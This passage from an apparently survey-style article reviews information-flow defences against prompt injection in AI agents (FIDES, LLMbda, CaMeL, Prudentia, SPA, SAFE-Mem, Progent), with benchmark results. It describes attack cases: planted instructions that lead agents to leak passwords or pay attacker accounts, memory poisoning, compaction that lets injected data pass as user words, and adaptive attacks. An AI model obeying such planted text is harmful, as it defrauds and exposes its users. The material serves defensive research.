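| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
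| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data leaks. The ordinary agent therefore lost nothing there, while GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some banking tasks failed by design because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file made the conversation untrusted and blocked the payment.

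Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. None succeeded against either agent with checks, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. But they had labelled every field where AgentDojo plants attacks as untrusted in advance, so the tests show only that the checks work when the labels are right.

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of passwords and post it publicly. The agent may read the file, but the conversation then counts as private, and the tool for posting public comments will not run. If the instructions had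 been to change a file, the integrity label would have blocked the change. By default the framework hides untrusted text from the main model, but developers can turn this off and rely on the checks alone. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant.

### What LLMbda can prove

Wu and colleagues' proof applies to one design. Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any agent, including agents that write and run their own code. They created LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value and the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, clear it or start a separate one, so a designer can build the dual-LLM pattern or another arrangement.

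Their main theorem concerns two runs of an agent with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted ones. A model's replies are partly random, so each run has a range of possible outcomes. If both runs are certain to finish, the trusted parts of their results have exactly the same probabilities. A run may also fail to finish, for example because a check stops it, and untrusted data may affect whether that happens. The theorem limits the resulting difference:

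Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

Here μ and ν are the probabilities of the trusted outcomes in the two runs, Δ is the statistical distance between them, and div is the chance that a run doesn't finish. If each run fails to finish 4% of the time, untrusted data can shift the probabilities of the trusted outcomes by at most 4 percentage points. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and also proved that the interpreter that runs the agents matches the theory.

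On its own, this guarantee would rule out paying the electricity bill, because the amount has to come from an email. LLMbda therefore has an explicit command for endorsement. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value can't expose secrets, whatever the attacker writes, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that the value is correct.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets a different standard for secrecy, also with machine-checked proofs. It counts an agent as secure if prompt injection reveals nothing beyond what a reference version of the agent would reveal, so leaks that the task involves anyway don't count.

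Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planner decides which values to endorse while writing the plan, before any outside data can influence it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs without attacks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Endorsement contributed to this result. When they removed it, two of the other models they tested completed fewer runs, with one falling from 36 to 30 and the other from 31 to 26.

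The attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs under attack across three models. Labels account for only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain, so separating the planner from the untrusted text was generally enough to defeat it.

Both successful attacks involved the same pairing of user request and injected request. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the file, as the user had asked. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't resolve such cases, because blocking only the false request would require judging the file's contents. A forged electricity bill would succeed in the same way, because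 it would have the same label as a real one.

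## What remains difficult for agents: labels, approvals, memory and adaptive attackers

Biba relied on officials to assign integrity levels. An agent keeps reading text that no official has checked, so software has to assign the labels, usually based on where the text came from.

### Wrong and missing labels

Most designs treat everything in the user's messages as High. This fails when a user copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat and asks for help with it. The pasted paragraph counts as High, so an instruction planted in it is trusted as much as the user's own request.

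Narisetty and colleagues take this objection from Willison and add the case of a missing label. In the released version of FIDES, data without a label counts as trusted. A developer who connects a new tool and forgets to label its results therefore gives strangers a way to influence a High agent. Biba's proof still holds in both cases, but the labels it starts from are wrong. Treating unlabelled data as Low would be safer, though the agent would refuse more legitimate actions until somebody supplied the labels.

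A label can also cover too much. In an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender can write anything in the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can mistake text in the body of one email for a second email from someone the user trusts. The model still carries out the user's task rather than a planted instruction, but it misidentifies who wrote what. A single label for the whole email can't prevent this, because it marks either the body as trusted or the address as untrusted.

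*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties trust to how each value is used, whereas Biba's model gives an object one level for every use. A log from an automated software test may supply the path of the file that failed, once a checker has confirmed that the path is valid for that purpose, but it can't supply the field that records whether someone has approved a change. In 400 test runs on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro's system completed 231 tasks safely and let no unauthorised action through.

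Labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a group of agents, each protected by CaMeL. A database agent and a coordinating agent receive planted text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. But when the text reaches an email agent, it goes directly to that agent's planner, which is supposed to see only trusted text. The attacker can then make the email agent send out private information.

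### Asking the user

Even with correct labels, some tasks require Low text to cause a High action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Both strict integrity and the low-water mark policy would block this, so somebody has to endorse the email or approve the calendar entry. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

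Many agents ask the user before every consequential action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

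An agent can also give careful users misleading information when it asks for approval. Choi and colleagues tested three coding agents that ask for confirmation before merging a code change. Text in the description of a malicious change made the model act as if it had already reviewed the code and found it harmless. The agent still asked the user to confirm, but the reasoning it displayed made the merge look safe.

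Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tried to reduce the number of questions. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defences, because these had to complete tasks with no human help while the ordinary agents had no restrictions at all. In practice, ordinary agents often stop for approval. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count v, the number of tool calls in a run that break the policy and need a person's approval. They report two measures:

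- Human-in-the-loop load is the total of v over all the tasks an agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k. TCR@0 therefore covers tasks it finishes without asking anyone.

The Prudentia agent adds planning to FIDES. Its tool descriptions state which calls need a trusted conversation, so the model can plan around the restrictions. Before the model opens a variable that hides untrusted text, it has to explain why and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the conversation trusted, or open it without endorsement and accept a lower integrity level for the conversation.

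Suppose an email contains ten tasks for an agent, each requiring a consequential call. The user answers one question if asked to endorse the email, or ten if asked to approve each call. If the user only wants to know what is in the email, the agent can open it without asking.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call had a load of 48.2 approvals. Adding labels and asking only about calls that broke the policy reduced the load to 32.4 without changing the share of tasks completed. FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, Prudentia had a load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

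Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites. The agent could do these tasks without opening any text written by other users, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website.

Kolluri and colleagues ran these experiments without people answering the approval requests. They counted the approvals that runs without attacks would have needed, and assumed that a person would grant those and reject any that came from an injection. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent would interrupt someone, but not how often that person would answer correctly. Endorsement also makes each answer matter more. If an attacker hides an eleventh item in the email, a user who endorses the whole email authorises that item too, whereas with separate approvals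 the user would have seen a question about it.

A program can sometimes do the endorsing instead, much as Clark and Wilson's certified procedures did. Santos-Grueiro's system can release one checked value to one field. For the meeting request, it could take only a time interval from the email and pass it only to the calendar's time field. The attacker could still propose a fake meeting, but couldn't use the email to choose a different tool.

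### Keeping labels in memory

Agents increasingly store what they read and use it in later conversations. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the stored number has lost its label, the agent may treat it as something the user supplied.

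SPA writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and a checker rejects the plan if it breaks the rules. Information may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s),

where C is the secrecy level and I the integrity level. These are the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules side by side. When SPA stores a result, it keeps the value, its label and a short description separately. The planner sees only the description on Tuesday, which is enough to tell that the invoice is available. When the plan retrieves the account number, the Low label comes back with it, and the checker rejects the payment.

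Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests. The table compares SPA with and without its label checks. The task completion figures come from runs without attacks.

| Test | Checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
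| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

The drawbacks of the checks are much clearer than their benefit, since only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when Girrens and Wang turned the checks off and let the planner read stored text directly. They acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed poisoning.

The system in *SAFE-Mem* tries to keep untrusted memories useful by labelling individual claims. Suppose a web page states that a company has approved a product. The agent can safely repeat this as something the page says, but it shouldn't later treat it as the user's own decision. SAFE-Mem ranks claims by how much they could control the agent's behaviour, from descriptions at the bottom through attributes, preferences and rules to permissions at the top. The level of a claim c is

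λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)),

where κ is the kind of claim it is and α is the strongest kind its source can establish. A web page can establish only descriptions, so a "permission" on a web page remains a description. Each request also needs claims of a certain level, and SAFE-Mem uses a claim only if its level is at least that high. This is Biba's reading rule with the request in place of the subject.

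On a benchmark of poisoned memories, SAFE-Mem reduced attack success from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent also correctly recalled what it had been asked to remember in 86.3% of cases, up from 75.9%. Another defence, which withheld every memory derived from outside content, stopped about as many attacks but reduced correct recall to 9.6%.

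Rewriting the attacks to exploit knowledge of SAFE-Mem's design, for instance by signing a document as the account owner, changed their success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points on the three models tested. But an attacker can still get past the labels by persuading the user to ask the agent to remember a claim, which raises the claim's level.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part and then continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary combines the user's words with text from documents and may not show which is which. Under the low-water mark rule, the summary should be labelled Low if any of its sources were Low.

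*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a message from the user. This undermines defences such as Progent, in which a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tool calls, and software checks each call against that policy. If Progent writes a new policy after compaction, the model treats the summary as the user's request.

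In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice contained a different account number, written as ordinary data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did, while policies based on the user's messages never allowed it. When writing summaries, advanced models were good at marking planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data.

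Fei and colleagues proved that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows one based on an attacker's record. For any system that sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote it,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable the two cases are, from 0 when they look identical to 1 when they never overlap. If a forged bill looks exactly like a real one, the distance is 0, and the system must accept the forgery as often as the real bill. To tell them apart, the system needs information about where they came from.

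Their solution gives Progent only the user's original messages, while the agent still reads the summary. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits nothing, so an attacker can stop the agent from acting but can't write its permissions. In 40 AgentDojo runs under attack, seven attacks succeeded when Progent read the summary, and none succeeded when only the agent read it. Progent still treats text that users paste into their messages as the users' own.

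### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most tests of these systems use a fixed set of attacks, so they show little about how well the systems resist an attacker who studies the defence first. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences that relied on training the model or filtering its input. The original results for most of these defences showed almost no successful attacks, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

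Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They repeated the study three times on AgentDojo tasks from banking, Slack and an office workspace. All the figures are for runs under attack.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
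| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was designed to make the model that writes Progent's policy permit a harmful action. It did no better than the standard attack, possibly because the changes also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. Narisetty and colleagues tested only one adaptive attack, on eight user tasks per setting, and no attack succeeded in the office setting even without a defence.

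Progent also checks the names and arguments of tool calls without tracking where the data came from, so it can't distinguish an account number supplied by the user from the same number supplied by a stranger. Its results therefore support checking actions outside the model, but they are only indirect evidence for Biba-style labels.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptation of attacks. A model repeatedly rewrites an attack, and its only feedback is whether each version succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the ten defences tested had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but adapted attacks did better against all of these except Progent. Against one filter, attack success rose from zero to 28.0%. Attacks were much more likely to succeed when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, as in the banking task that CaMeL and LLMbda also struggled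 with.

CaMeL provides more direct evidence for labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 141 banking runs in which 138 of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded with CaMeL's checks off and none succeeded with them on. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL against 108 harder attacks that disguise untrusted data as trusted data. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-5.2, although ordinary injections almost never worked. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's decisions, stopped all 108 attacks. Every other defence, including CaMeL's normal mode, let through 22.2% to 50.0% of them.

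This is good evidence that tracking the origin of data can stop attacks that other defences miss. But Choi and colleagues designed the attacks to exploit a general weakness in agents, not to defeat CaMeL's strict mode. They also warn that such detailed tracking often makes agents less useful, especially with long, unstructured pages. Narisetty and colleagues noted in June 2026 that CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems still lacked a standard, independent test against adaptive attackers.

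### False summaries

An attacker can also do harm without making the agent act. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a notice that appears to come from the electricity company. The notice falsely claims that the company has a new bank account, and the agent repeats the claim. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on tool calls don't stop misleading text, and that CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem. Santos-Grueiro likewise excludes the influence of copied text on human readers.

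SPA can check the text it displays and remove anything below a required integrity level. But if it required High text, it would also hide accurate summaries of outside emails. If it showed the source of a summary, the user would know where the claims came from, but not whether they were true. If the user believes the summary and types the new account number from it into a payment request, the system labels the number High.
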